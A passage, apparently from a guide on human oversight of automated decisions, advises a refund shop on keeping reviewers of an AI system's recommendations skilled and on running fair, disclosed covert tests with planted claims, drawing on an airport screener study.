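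*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling practice without the machine and measuring how many planted faults people catch unaided. The shop could hide the system's recommendation on five claims per reviewer each day. If deciding unaided takes an extra minute per claim, this adds 25 minutes a day across the team. New employees need more of this practice because they may never have decided claims without the system.

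Reviewers' training should include cases where the system's recommendation is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the conditions for competent oversight and adds that overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career. Reviewers who have practised spotting errors still have a reason not to look for them if they lose a bonus for working slowly.

### Testing staff without notice

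A planted case deceives the reviewer for a few minutes. The shop should keep the timing secret, because reviewers who can identify the tests will pay attention only to those, but it doesn't need to hide the programme. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that false images were used to monitor their performance, and the airport discussed the result of each covert test with those involved. The shop should likewise tell reviewers that it plants cases, roughly how often, who sees the results and what the results can lead to.

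Rewarding or penalising reviewers based on their scores requires much better evidence than giving them feedback. Some airports reward or penalise screeners this way, but in the last six months that Buser and colleagues studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, the minimum for decisions about individuals. The shop should use early results to improve its review screen and training, and should let a reviewer see and dispute any case that counts against her. If all five reviewers miss the same planted claim, the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

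Customers haven't agreed to take part in the tests, so the auditor should invent the people in the planted claims instead of copying real customers' details. The auditor should also pause the tests when the queue is long enough to delay real refunds. An office that handles disability payments has to be especially careful that a planted case can't stop anyone's money.

Frequent tests can also teach people to treat real warnings as tests. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no test image. A refund reviewer could similarly dismiss a strange claim as the auditor's test. The shop should therefore require the same response to every suspicious claim, and reveal that one was a test only after the reviewer has acted.
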